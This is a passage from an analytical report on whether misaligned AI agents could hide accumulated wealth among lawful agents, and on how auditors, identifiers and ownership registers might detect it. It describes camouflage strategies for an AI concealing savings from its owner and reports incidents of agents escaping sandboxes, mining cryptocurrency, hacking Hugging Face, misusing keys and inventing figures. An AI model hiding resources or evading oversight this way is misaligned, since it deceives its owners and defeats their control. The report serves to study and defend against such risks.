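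For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's own agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By that standard, they had a time horizon of only a few hours, far short of 27 hours. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring the training of new models, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code to run finished models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that charts like METR's greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. It adds that between June and October the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than those charts would predict.

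That higher standard is probably closer to what a shop owner would want before giving an agent control of the bank account. But OpenAI's agents improved quickly on its tasks. In March they completed 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35 percent of tasks twice as long. If agents keep improving at this rate but still need a few more years to become reliable, shops and banks will have time to adopt them in large numbers. Birch's agent might then be operating among a million lawful ones.

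## How much an AI could keep while looking like an ordinary business

Even among a million lawful agents, Birch's agent has to keep accounts that look normal for a poster shop, which limits how much it can save. Birch's reserve of $96,000 covers about three months of the shop's spending, which is reasonable preparation for a bad season. If the agent set aside $4,000 a month for ten years and sales stayed the same, the reserve would reach $480,000, as much as the shop sells in a year. The owner would probably ask what it was for, or take the money out. The agent could save more without raising questions only if the shop grew.

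### Ordinary returns build power slowly

Suppose a misaligned AI runs an investment fund that earns 10 percent a year, and nobody withdraws anything. If total wealth grows by 5 percent a year, the fund's share of it grows by about 4.8 percent a year (1.10/1.05 − 1) and doubles in about 15 years (ln 2 / ln(1.10/1.05)). In a takeoff that lasts five years, the share would rise by only about a quarter.

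If the fund starts with $1 billion, the world has $500 trillion of wealth, and the fund earns ordinary returns, it needs about 180 years to own 1 percent of the world's wealth. At 50 percent a year it would need only 24 years, but it would be famous long before then. Looking ordinary therefore delays the AI by more than 150 years.

The delay matters less to an AI with modest needs. At 10 percent a year, $96,000 grows to about $400,000 in 15 years even if the AI adds nothing. That would be enough to rent a lot of computers.

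### When doubling every year is ordinary

In an economy full of AI, ordinary businesses may grow much faster, so a misaligned AI may not have to build its wealth so slowly. If lawful AI firms double in size every year, a misaligned one can turn $1 million into about $1 billion in ten years (2¹⁰ is 1,024) without standing out.

The misaligned firm's power would grow too, though less than a thousandfold. Suppose AI firms start with 1 percent of all wealth and double theirs every year, while all other wealth grows by 5 percent a year. After ten years, total wealth is about 12 times as large, and AI firms own 86 percent of it. The misaligned firm is still an average AI firm, but its share of all wealth has risen 86-fold, while the fund's share would have risen 1.6-fold. By then total wealth would be growing by more than 80 percent a year, so this could happen only late in a takeoff, or in an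 extremely rapid one.

The example also assumes that every AI firm grows at the same rate. If a random half of them doubled each year while the rest stood still, only one firm in 1,024 would double ten years in a row. Out of a million firms, that is fewer than 1,000, few enough for investigators to read all their files. So fast growth is good cover only if it is common and steady, and it provides much less cover if a few very successful firms account for the high average.

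### How fast AI companies grow now

Some lawful AI businesses already do much more than double their revenue each year. Anthropic's revenue grew about 800-fold, from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Doubling every year would have produced an eightfold increase. By May 2026, the company's annualized revenue had reached $47 billion (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in a year to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

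A company's revenue can grow fast, however, and still leave it little to put aside. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026) puts Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 at $80.7 billion, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Most of the loss was an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's value, but Anthropic has also promised to spend about $900 billion, mainly on computing.

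What counts as ordinary growth can also change within months. Anthropic's revenue rose by more than 140 percent in the second quarter and by about 47 percent in the third. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue had not grown for two months. If growth stalled across the industry, a misaligned firm would have to slow down too or begin to stand out.

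These companies also attracted attention. Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public runs to nearly 440 pages, and the first of its 88 risk factors is that its models may behave "in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Two or three firms with extraordinary growth attract investors, auditors and journalists, so a misaligned AI's business could grow that fast without standing out only if thousands of others did too.

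A misaligned AI might do better to take a small part of a large firm's money. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, Mint reports. On revenue of $33 billion, that is roughly $2 billion. No AI stole this money, but it shows how much a company can take in against its own rules during a boom. An AI that took one percent of the same revenue would get $330 million.

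### What agents usually take from their employers

Economists have long studied how much people can take from those they work for. They call anyone who acts for someone else an agent, and the person he acts for the principal. An agent who knows or does things the principal cannot see may gain more than it would otherwise take to hire him. They call this extra gain an "agency rent".

*Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019) uses this research to argue against Christiano's story of AIs that gain influence by being useful. Hanson, an economist, thought agency rents probably grow in proportion to the work. If Birch's agent could keep 2 percent of sales for itself, it would get $9,600 a year. If sales grew tenfold, it would get $96,000, still 2 percent of sales.

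Hanson added that economists have not found smarter agents to be more of a problem, all else equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents are still modest. His example was a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who has to hire people to manage a fortune. It is far from obvious that the child would be worse off with more capable managers. Hanson thought that anyone who expected AI to be radically different should have to explain why.

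The answer to Hanson is that agency models cover failures on the delegated task, while Christiano worries about what happens afterwards. If a manager spent his bonus on a gun and robbed his employer, the robbery would not count as an agency rent. Ordinary rents are enough for Christiano's story, provided that AIs save them. Suppose AIs keep 2 percent of the economy's output and save all of it, while people save 18 percent of output and consume the rest. AIs would then own a tenth of all new savings. Hanson accepted that AIs who had to be paid might save, and might eventually control most capital, but he regarded this as a separate and well-known concern.

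Most agency models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do and that courts will enforce the contract. Birch's owner has never imagined that the shop's AI might want to run secret copies of itself, so he wouldn't think to forbid it. Economists have very rarely modelled a principal who is less capable than the agent. The child monarch is therefore a better comparison than most formal models, and many child monarchs had regents who served their own interests.

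Agents tend to earn larger rents when their work is complicated and hard to monitor, but smaller ones when the principal can choose among many similar agents. The second finding favours an AI's owner, because a developer can copy a good agent at once, whereas training a human manager takes years. An agent that shuts down after each task also cannot carry anything forward. Hanson's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that AIs will take a much larger cut of each dollar as they get smarter. It is a weaker reason to expect them to stay poor, because that depends on whether they can keep what they take.

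### A model of diverted computing

The model of diversion by Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, also predicts how much computing capacity an agent will divert, though not how much wealth it could save. Suppose the agent diverts *b* of its firm's capacity, *A*, to the unauthorised task, such as passing tests without doing what the tests are meant to check. It then has *A* − *b* left for useful work, and it chooses *b* to make this sum as large as possible:

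*m* × Π(*A* − *b*) + ψ log(1 + *b*/*b*₀)

Π is the firm's profit, and *m* is the fraction of profit that people can expect to keep, allowing for the chance of a disaster. The second term is the agent's score on the unauthorised task. ψ is the weight the agent gives this score, and *b*₀ determines how quickly further diversion stops adding much to it.

The agent goes on diverting until one more unit would cost it as much in expected profit as it would gain in score. This gives the model's first-order condition, in which Π′ is the extra profit from one more unit of useful work:

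*m* × Π′(*A* − *b*) = ψ / (*b*₀ + *b*)

In one of Pinter's numerical examples, *A* is 1, ψ is 0.023 and *b*₀ is 0.1. If the agent has diverted nothing, moving a little capacity to the unauthorised task raises its score at a rate of 0.23 and reduces profit at a rate of 0.20, so it diverts some. With no chance of disaster, it would stop after diverting 1.4 percent of its capacity, when both rates would be about 0.202. If ψ were 0.020 or less, it would divert nothing, so an agent can have a misaligned goal and never act on it.

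#### How prices restrain diversion

As agents divert more of their capacity, the remaining useful computing becomes more valuable, partly because there is less of it. Firms also want fewer workers, so wages fall, and cheaper labor makes useful computing more profitable. Pinter calls this price discipline. If every agent diverted 10 percent of its capacity, the value of the next unit of useful computing would rise by about 7 percent with wages fixed and by about 9 percent once wages had fallen, so most of the increase in this example comes from scarcity.

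Price discipline works only on an agent that cares about profit. Pinter's agent might care because the firm's revenue pays for its computing. Birch's agent cares because it can add to the reserve only if the shop makes money. An agent that was about to leave with the reserve would have no such reason to care.

#### How shared risk weakens the restraint

Diversion at one firm can also hurt the others, for instance when a failure spreads through shared software. In the model, a disaster strikes all firms together with probability 1 − exp(−ξ*X*), where *X* is total diversion and ξ measures how dangerous it is. The disaster destroys part of what firms produce but doesn't affect the agents' scores. Agents that expect a disaster therefore have less reason to do useful work but just as much reason to pursue the score, so they divert more, which makes the disaster more likely.

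In the same example, ξ is 5 and a disaster destroys 99 percent of output. The economy can settle into either of two stable equilibria. In one, agents divert about 3 percent of capacity and the chance of a disaster is about 14 percent. In the other, they divert about 87 percent and a disaster is almost certain. A third equilibrium, at 35 percent, is unstable because a small change in agents' expectations would move them away from it. Agents have the same goals in all three equilibria, and only their expectations of what other agents will do differ.

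An agent's record would then be an unreliable guide to its future behavior. Agents that had diverted 3 percent for years might start to divert 87 percent because they expected the others to do the same. That resembles Christiano's fear that many automated systems could fail together, although Pinter does not model how an economy would move from one equilibrium to the other.

The feedback depends on the score being safer than profits, and would disappear if a disaster reduced both in the same proportion. A test result may well survive a disaster, but Birch would lose its reserve if its bank collapsed. An AI with savings would therefore have more reason than Pinter's agents to prevent a disaster, unless it kept its savings somewhere safe or expected to gain from the disorder.

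#### Checks, shared control and automation

In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that make the unauthorised task less attractive. If all firms check more, their agents divert less. But firms then produce more and compete for workers, so wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and brings back some of the diversion. If diversion posed no shared danger, owners would spend slightly too much on checks.

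The gain is clearer when firms pay for the checks by buying less AI. As long as the feedback from shared risk isn't too strong, moving a small amount of spending from AI to checks reduces both diversion and the risk of disaster without reducing useful output. For Birch, this would mean running the shop with less computing and spending the savings on a bookkeeper.

In another version, one controller directs the agents at many firms, as a single AI might if it ran a million poster shops. When these agents divert capacity, wages fall for all the firms, which makes diversion less costly to the controller. But diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt all the firms. Putting more firms under one controller can therefore raise or lower diversion. If the risk of disaster has the greater effect, the controller takes less from each firm, and investigators have less to find.

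Automation can also reduce diversion. When Pinter lets AI take over more tasks, lowering labour's share of income from 65 to 55 percent, diversion falls from 11.4 to 6.6 percent of capacity because useful work becomes more rewarding. This comparison holds the amount of AI fixed, but firms that automated more would probably install more AI, and in this version of the model extra capacity increases diversion.

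#### How much diversion to expect

Nobody has good measurements of these quantities, so Pinter asked four AI models, three times each, for plausible values in an imaginary economy of 10,000 software firms over one year. The models' central answers imply that agents would divert 1.0 to 6.6 percent of capacity and that the chance of a disaster would be 0.1 to 1.3 percent. Each of the twelve sets of answers gives a single equilibrium, and shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

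The models also supplied 36 scenarios, including some very bad ones. Two of them give disaster probabilities of about 68 and 83 percent.

These figures are weak evidence about real agents. The calculation produces low diversion largely because the AI models assumed low diversion. Before any effect of shared risk, Claude and GPT put it at roughly 1 to 2 percent, and Gemini and Grok put it at 4 to 6.5 percent. The models also counted different things as diversion, and they were judging systems much like themselves.

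Even accurate figures would not give the size of an AI's fortune. Suppose Birch spends $1,000 a month on computing. An agent that diverted 6.6 percent of it would get $66 worth of computing a month, and would have to use it immediately because nobody can store computing time. The same agent puts $4,000 a month into the reserve. Pinter extends the model over many periods, but only households save in that version. To build up wealth from diverted computing, an agent would have to use the computing to make something and sell it, and the buyer's payment would leave a record.

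### Unchecked work during a boom

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that agents do more and more work that nobody can afford to check, because the cost of having AI do a task falls faster than the cost of checking the result. The cost of doing the task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. Checking depends on people, and its cost equals an expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes for the outcome to show whether the work was good, divided by the expert's experience.

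Some of that work will not be what people wanted. Catalini and colleagues write the amount as

*X* = (1 − τ)(1 − *s*)*L*

where *L* is the total amount of work by agents, *s* is the share that people can afford to check, and τ measures how well aligned the agents are, from 0 to 1. Suppose agents do 1,000 units of work, people can check 70 percent of it, and τ is 0.9. Then *X* is 30. If agents later do 10,000 units and people can check only 40 percent, *X* is 600. The amount of work has risen tenfold and the amount of bad work twentyfold, although the agents are as well aligned as before. In the full model alignment gets worse too, because uncorrected agents drift further from what people intended.

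The bad work passes automated tests and meets its targets, so measured output booms. But it also uses up real resources, so in the model capital grows each year by output minus consumption, depreciation and *X*. People discover the problem only when the delayed results come in, perhaps all at once. One of the paper's examples is Zillow, an American property company whose pricing algorithm systematically overvalued homes until its home-buying business collapsed in 2021.

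In the model, misaligned work leaves behind debts and defects that the boom hides, so society has less capital than its accounts suggest. Birch's agent instead hides the purpose of its reserve. The money is real, and the accounts state it correctly. If many agents saved as Birch's does, the economy would be as rich as it looked, but people would be mistaken about what some of the wealth was for.

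The formula for the cost of checking fits Birch better. If owners can tell within a month whether an invoice is right, but can tell only after ten years what the reserve is for, checking the reserve's purpose costs 120 times as much as checking the invoice. A boom would make owners less willing to check, since few people investigate an agent that is making them rich.

The pessimistic result depends on two assumptions. The first is that checked work contains no misalignment, which overestimates the checkers, because an accountant could go through every entry in Birch's books and find nothing wrong. The second is that AI cannot take over much of the checking, because an AI checker tends to miss the same errors as the AI it checks. Anthropic's two AI shopkeepers had this problem. But if developers can build checkers that make different mistakes, the share of work that people can check could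 rise along with the amount of work. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect that better tools for observing agents, simulated practice for human experts, and AIs that act cautiously when unsupervised could prevent the collapse.

Owners can also limit what an AI accumulates without checking why it is saving. If Birch's owner withdrew everything above three months' spending at the end of each year, Birch would never start a year with more than $93,000 in reserve. Alder's owner could do the same and lose very little, since Alder's agent wants the money only for a bad season. The rule would be harder to apply to a firm that doubled every year, because its agent could truthfully say that the business needed the cash to grow.

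## How AI systems that took resources were noticed

Withdrawing the surplus each year limits only the money that an AI leaves in its owner's account. The AI systems caught taking resources so far took mostly computing power, passwords and data. People noticed them through security software, a crashed server and public web logs. The developers' and victims' reports mention no bank, accountant or tax inspector.

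### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

In 2025 a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba was training a programming agent called ROME. The agent began using some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency, earning digital coins by doing calculations for a payment network. Mining was not part of its tasks or needed to complete them. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, says the agent also opened a hidden connection from one of Alibaba's machines to an outside computer.

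Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside intruder or a mistake in the network settings. But the violations recurred irregularly across training runs, so the team compared the alarm times with its logs of the agent's actions and found that the alarms coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

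This is the closest recorded case to an AI building up wealth, because mining turns diverted computing power into coins the agent could keep. The report doesn't say how much the agent had mined, or for how long, when the alarms went off, and it gives no sign that the agent had plans for the coins. It describes the mining as a side effect of training the agent to use tools.

The mining also raised the team's costs, so someone might eventually have noticed it in the bills. But training already uses a lot of computing, and the increase could have been mistaken for ordinary training costs. The firewall caught the agent because mining produces unusual traffic. If the agent had earned the same coins by writing software for customers over an approved connection, the firewall would have had no unusual traffic to flag.

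The team then restricted the agent more tightly and changed its training, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. Small failures are supposed to help by prompting fixes like these, but the fixes would not help if the agent learned only to evade the firewall.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had set them 898 hacking problems inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out, found one another and worked together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved.

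The agents were trying to get a better test score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had solved 198 of the problems before, and that 93 percent of the problems the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents had already gotten the right answers by cheating, but they kept hacking because they expected the grader to also check how they had found the answers. The grader did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

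Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private collections of code, and read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems. Nobody has reported that they took money, but an AI with this much access would have little need for it.

The timeline below follows OpenAI's account. The attack dates come from Hugging Face, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* is the source for the June alert.

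| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal OpenAI server, which becomes a message board |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team sees one do it |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the message board, but testing continues |
| July 4 | The agents' heavy use crashes the server |
| July 8 | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the server, and agents set up a new message board the same day |
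| July 9–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual use of passwords and keys |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

Hugging Face noticed the attack within a week of its start. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits software that uses a language model to sort real security signals from everyday noise. AI also helped the company reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of the usual days. This is good evidence that defenders' tools can improve along with the systems they monitor. But Hugging Face could tell only that an AI had attacked it, not which model, and it learned whose agents were responsible only after OpenAI had traced them.

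OpenAI's staff, by contrast, knew whose agents they were, and one team had seen worrying behaviour almost eight weeks before the alert of July 19. But the people who handled the crash in early July didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. They treated the crash as a security fault, removed the passwords and keys that the agents had exposed, and restarted the tests. The delay came from working out what the agents' activity was for, since records of it existed all along.

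The attack would have taken even longer to notice if the agents had been quieter. They crashed a server, and most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune's July article. By contrast, Birch's agent makes a few ordinary payments a day, and they all go through. Investigators also had the agents' written reasoning, in which one agent noted that the group had "diverged" from its original task. Such reasoning may help investigators less in future. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had tested its next model, Astra, and found that its reasoning reveals substantially less about misbehaviour.

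OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". In response, it locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some training and put more computing into monitoring. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. This is a clear example of how a slow takeoff could help defenders, because the AIs failed visibly and early enough for developers to respond.

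### The websites that outsiders found

OpenAI's disclosures in July and August did not cover everything its agents had done. In early September, a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective found that AI agents had been posting messages to one another on an obscure German wiki. Within days, researchers had found similar activity on at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). These agents apparently came from OpenAI too, but they had permission to use the web, so they didn't have to escape from anything, which could have set off an alarm.

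The agents took very little. They left notes on other people's websites. They also found access keys that careless owners had left exposed and used them to collect crime figures from an FBI site. The figures were public, and the keys only got the agents past a barrier against automated visitors.

The AI agents left traces in plain view. They made nearly 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. At Vanderbilt University, they requested one news page tens of thousands of times, and a public statistics page recorded their queries along with somebody's access key. Nobody lost enough to complain, and up to four months passed before anyone outside OpenAI connected these traces to AI agents.

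OpenAI officials already knew about the German wiki and had chosen not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting cited in Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The company said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had reported before. That may well be true, but a misaligned AI saving money lawfully wouldn't be a security incident either.

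On September 16, OpenAI published six incidents and promised to report more of them, sooner. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that the company had discovered several of them as far back as May 25, almost four months earlier. In one of these, a model answering a question about earnings in a California county used an exposed key without permission, failed to get the figures and made them up. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two of these "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

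### California's lawsuit and Arizona's investigation

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026) reports that the complaint says OpenAI had made only 27 incidents public.

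If those 27 were all among the 80, the public would know about at most about a third of the cases OpenAI had counted. The share could be lower, because some of the published incidents involve models hiding mistakes from users, which California might not call a loss of control. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) points out that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and notified the organisations affected, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

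Two days later, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said her office had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". Mayes would not name the other companies or the banks, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. She did not explain what the agents had done, and her office had announced no charges by late November.

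This could be the first case in which a bank's records mattered, or something much more ordinary. "Infiltration" might mean that agents broke into banks' computers, or only that they logged in with passwords their users had given them, a practice American banks had begun to block a month earlier. Only evidence that agents had moved money for their own purposes would bear directly on whether banks can detect a misaligned AI's wealth. Infobae mentions that outages at some banks in November added to fears of attacks by agents, but nobody has disclosed such an attack.

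### A forecast of 100,000 rogue AIs

Ånestrand (2025) expected far more AI systems to have taken resources by now. His scenario, the Rogue Replication Timeline, is a more chaotic variation on *AI 2027*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project. In it, somebody releases a capable open model in mid-2026, and AIs begin copying themselves across rented computers without human control. By November 2026 there are about 100,000 of them, of which 70 percent mainly try to earn money and another 20 percent work on cyberwarfare.

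Nobody has reported anything on that scale. The Hugging Face attack involved about 1 percent as many agents, which ran on OpenAI's computers and earned nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

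Most of the 70,000 AIs earning money in the scenario would not count as misaligned in this report. People send them out to do this, and the AIs pay the proceeds into those people's accounts. They are "rogue" in Ånestrand's sense because nobody can control them any longer, even if they still follow their instructions.

The absence of reports is good evidence against the scenario as Ånestrand wrote it, because he predicted that many of the rogue AIs would break the law, governments would set up teams to hunt them, and the public would briefly panic. It is much weaker evidence against a version in which the AIs attract less attention. If 70,000 AIs each spent $1,000 a month on computing, they would spend $70 million a month, about as much as Harvey counted in a year of agents' x402 payments. That spending would have been obvious in the x402 figures, but it could have gone through ordinary bank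 accounts without changing any published statistic.

### Which failures reach the record

The record supports the premise that weak systems fail early and visibly. ROME's mining and the agents' attack on Hugging Face were conspicuous, and both led developers to change what they were doing. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25, the agent overstepped its task and deceived somebody, and in 5 it took steps that might have fooled the user even if the user had looked more closely. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

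However, an agent that had erased the evidence would have been much less likely to appear in the catalogue. METR acknowledges that the companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. Anthropic's reports on its own models supplied 21 of the 44 cases and an OpenAI blog post supplied 3, which probably reflects how much each company had published rather than how often its agents misbehaved. A company that looked less carefully or published less would therefore seem safer in the catalogue.

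Break-ins and stolen keys are also easier to notice than lawfully earned savings, because they have victims and leave traces that security software can recognise. None of these cases involved an AI putting aside money it had earned lawfully. One likely reason is that agents are still bad at earning money, since even the businesses in Andon Labs' November trial all lost money. It is also possible that AIs do save money this way and nobody recognises it. We can't tell from the incident record which explanation is right, because the record would not include an AI whose saving went unnoticed.

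### How much silence proves

Suppose 100 AIs are saving money as Birch's agent does, and each has had an independent 5 percent chance of being caught by now. The chance that none has been caught is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent. If no such AIs existed, there would certainly be none to catch. Having caught none should therefore reduce the odds that the 100 exist by a factor of about 170. But if camouflage works so well that each has had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being caught, the chance of having caught none is 99 percent, and the odds stay almost unchanged.

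If nobody has reported a misaligned AI accumulating wealth, that is evidence against it happening only to the extent that somebody would have noticed. The lack of reports doesn't support the claim that a slow takeoff would hide such wealth either, since there would also be no reports if no misaligned AI were accumulating any.

Investigators can sometimes estimate how many incidents they have missed by comparing two searches. Suppose a developer's monitors find 40 incidents, outside researchers find 20, and 10 are on both lists. The monitors caught half of what the outsiders found, so if they caught half of everything, there were about 80 incidents. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The method assumes that all incidents are about equally easy to find and that the searches are independent. If some incidents leave no trace, the estimate will be too low, because those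 incidents will be missing from both lists.

A developer can also review its agents' work instead of waiting for somebody to complain. OpenAI has used a model to check tens of millions of task records from its internal coding agents. According to AiNews, the system found every incident that employees had reported, along with others they had missed. A lack of employee reports therefore seems to be poor evidence that nothing is wrong. The result also gives more reason to trust the monitor when it flags nothing, at least for misbehaviour it can recognise in work it covers. But KPBS reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

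The most useful evidence about the economy as a whole would come from auditing randomly chosen agents. Inspecting suspicious firms shows only how many of those firms are guilty, and voluntary disclosures show only what companies are willing to publish. Even METR's risk assessment let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. Random sampling avoids these biases because neither the agent nor its owner decides who gets audited.

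If auditors check *n* agents at random and find none misaligned, and each audit would certainly have recognised a misaligned agent, they can be 95 percent confident that the share of misaligned agents, *p*, is below about 3/*n*. (At that share, the chance of finding none, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is about 5 percent.) With 3,000 clean audits, the limit is 1 in 1,000. In an economy with a million agents, that still allows for up to 1,000 misaligned ones, and lowering that number to 100 would take 30,000 clean audits.

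If an audit recognises a misaligned agent only with probability *s*, the limit rises to 3/(*ns*), so auditors who recognise one in ten such agents need 300,000 clean audits to reach the same conclusion. For agents like Birch's and auditors who read only ledgers, *s* is zero, so even a million clean audits would be no evidence that such agents are rare.

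## Records that could tell misaligned wealth from lawful wealth

The best reply to the camouflage claim is that a crowd of lawful agents hides a misaligned one only while nobody has labelled the agents, and that a slow takeoff gives people years to label them. Besides ledgers, four kinds of record might help auditors. They cover who is responsible for an agent, who owns the business it runs, how much computing it uses, and what it finally spends its money on.

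### Who is responsible for an agent

An aircraft's tail number lets an inspector look up its repairs and past incidents. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar IDs for AI. Each ID would belong to one running copy of a system, working for one user, and would link to information such as the model's documentation and any incidents it had caused. It would also list the agents that this copy had started. If Birch's agent began running copies of itself and the copies carried IDs, each ID would lead back to the poster shop.

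*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes how to verify the identity of a responsible person or company and tie an agent's actions to them, much as a licence plate ties a car to its driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it for a legal case, as internet providers do with their customers' details.

Financial firms call such checks "know your agent", after the "know your customer" rules that make banks verify who opens an account. According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a firm should know who owns and operates an agent, which model it runs on, which accounts it can use, how much it may transfer and how to withdraw its authority. It should also keep checking, because agents' models and tools change. An International Monetary Fund note, *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), calls on regulators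 to require verified identities for financial bots, according to PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent*.

The most useful entry for catching diversion would be a record of what the owner has authorised. Most payment rules assume that somebody approved each payment, but Fintech News Singapore points out that agents often work under a general mandate instead. GLEIF (2026), the foundation that oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, proposes "Agent Mandate Credentials", digital proof of who an agent is, which organisation it belongs to and what it may do. If Birch's mandate covered stock, rent and taxes, a bank's software could detect that a payment to a computing company fell outside it. But the mandate would not explain why Birch pays too much for picture frames, because it allows Birch to buy frames.

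Identifiers therefore weaken camouflage by number, since investigators could sort agents by owner and model instead of opening files one at a time. They also weaken camouflage by resemblance where a mandate is specific enough, but they do not affect camouflage by purpose. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) separates an agent's identity from evidence of how reliably it behaves, and Birch's agent would pass any identity check because it runs on the right model for the right owner.

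#### Certificates of good behaviour

An ID could also carry a certificate that somebody had tested the agent, but this would help only if the test could detect a hidden goal. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite the precedent of TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites and often did not carry out the checks it advertised. One study found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because dubious sites had more to gain from looking respectable. A misaligned agent that needed its owner's trust would have a similar reason to want a certificate.

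#### Who holds the identifiers now

No single organisation holds these records. According to an opinion article in American Banker, Mastercard ties agents to individual cardholders, Visa lets merchants verify an agent through a digital signature, and FIS, which supplies technology to banks, offers a service that combines know-your-agent data with card details. Software platforms also issue identifiers, each in its own format. Birch's agent might therefore have three IDs that nobody has matched.

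Governments have only begun to work on a common approach to identifying AI agents. In February 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, published a concept paper proposing a demonstration of how businesses could identify their agents, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's work is not binding, though regulators and industry often follow it. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether agent identifiers would work at scale.

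### Who owns the business

A register of beneficial owners names the people who ultimately control and profit from companies. It could weaken camouflage by number, in which a fortune is split into many small holdings. If 100 accounts of $10,000 each belong to 20 companies, and the register shows that one person owns all 20, investigators can treat the accounts as a single fortune of $1 million. A register can also help against camouflage by resemblance. Birch's expensive frames would look more suspicious if the frame supplier had the same hidden owner as several other suppliers that AI-run shops overpaid.

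Governments hold these registers, and some now cover fewer companies or are open to fewer people. A 2021 US law required many companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there must report. Neither Alder nor Birch, if American, would have to. In the European Union, member states keep registers, but in November 2022 the EU's highest court struck down the rule that opened them to everybody. A 2024 directive gives access to authorities, to firms that must check their customers, and to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists.

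Private identifier systems supply some of the missing ownership information. GLEIF says its system records "who owns whom" for more than 3.4 million legal entities, though it has an interest in promoting the system. Small shops rarely need such an identifier.

Even a complete and correct register would list Birch's human owner but not its AI agent. The US law defines a beneficial owner as an individual who owns at least a quarter of a company or has substantial control over it. The agent has a good deal of control over Birch, but the form has no field for it because it is not an individual.

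*How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation", that would close this gap. Identifiable humans would own the company, AIs would run it, and it could own property and make contracts. Each of its acts would need the company's unique digital certificate to be legally valid. The AI in charge could give other AIs limited permission to use the certificate, for example to order stock but not to borrow money. If the law required AI-run businesses to take this form, a government could add up the wealth under AI control.

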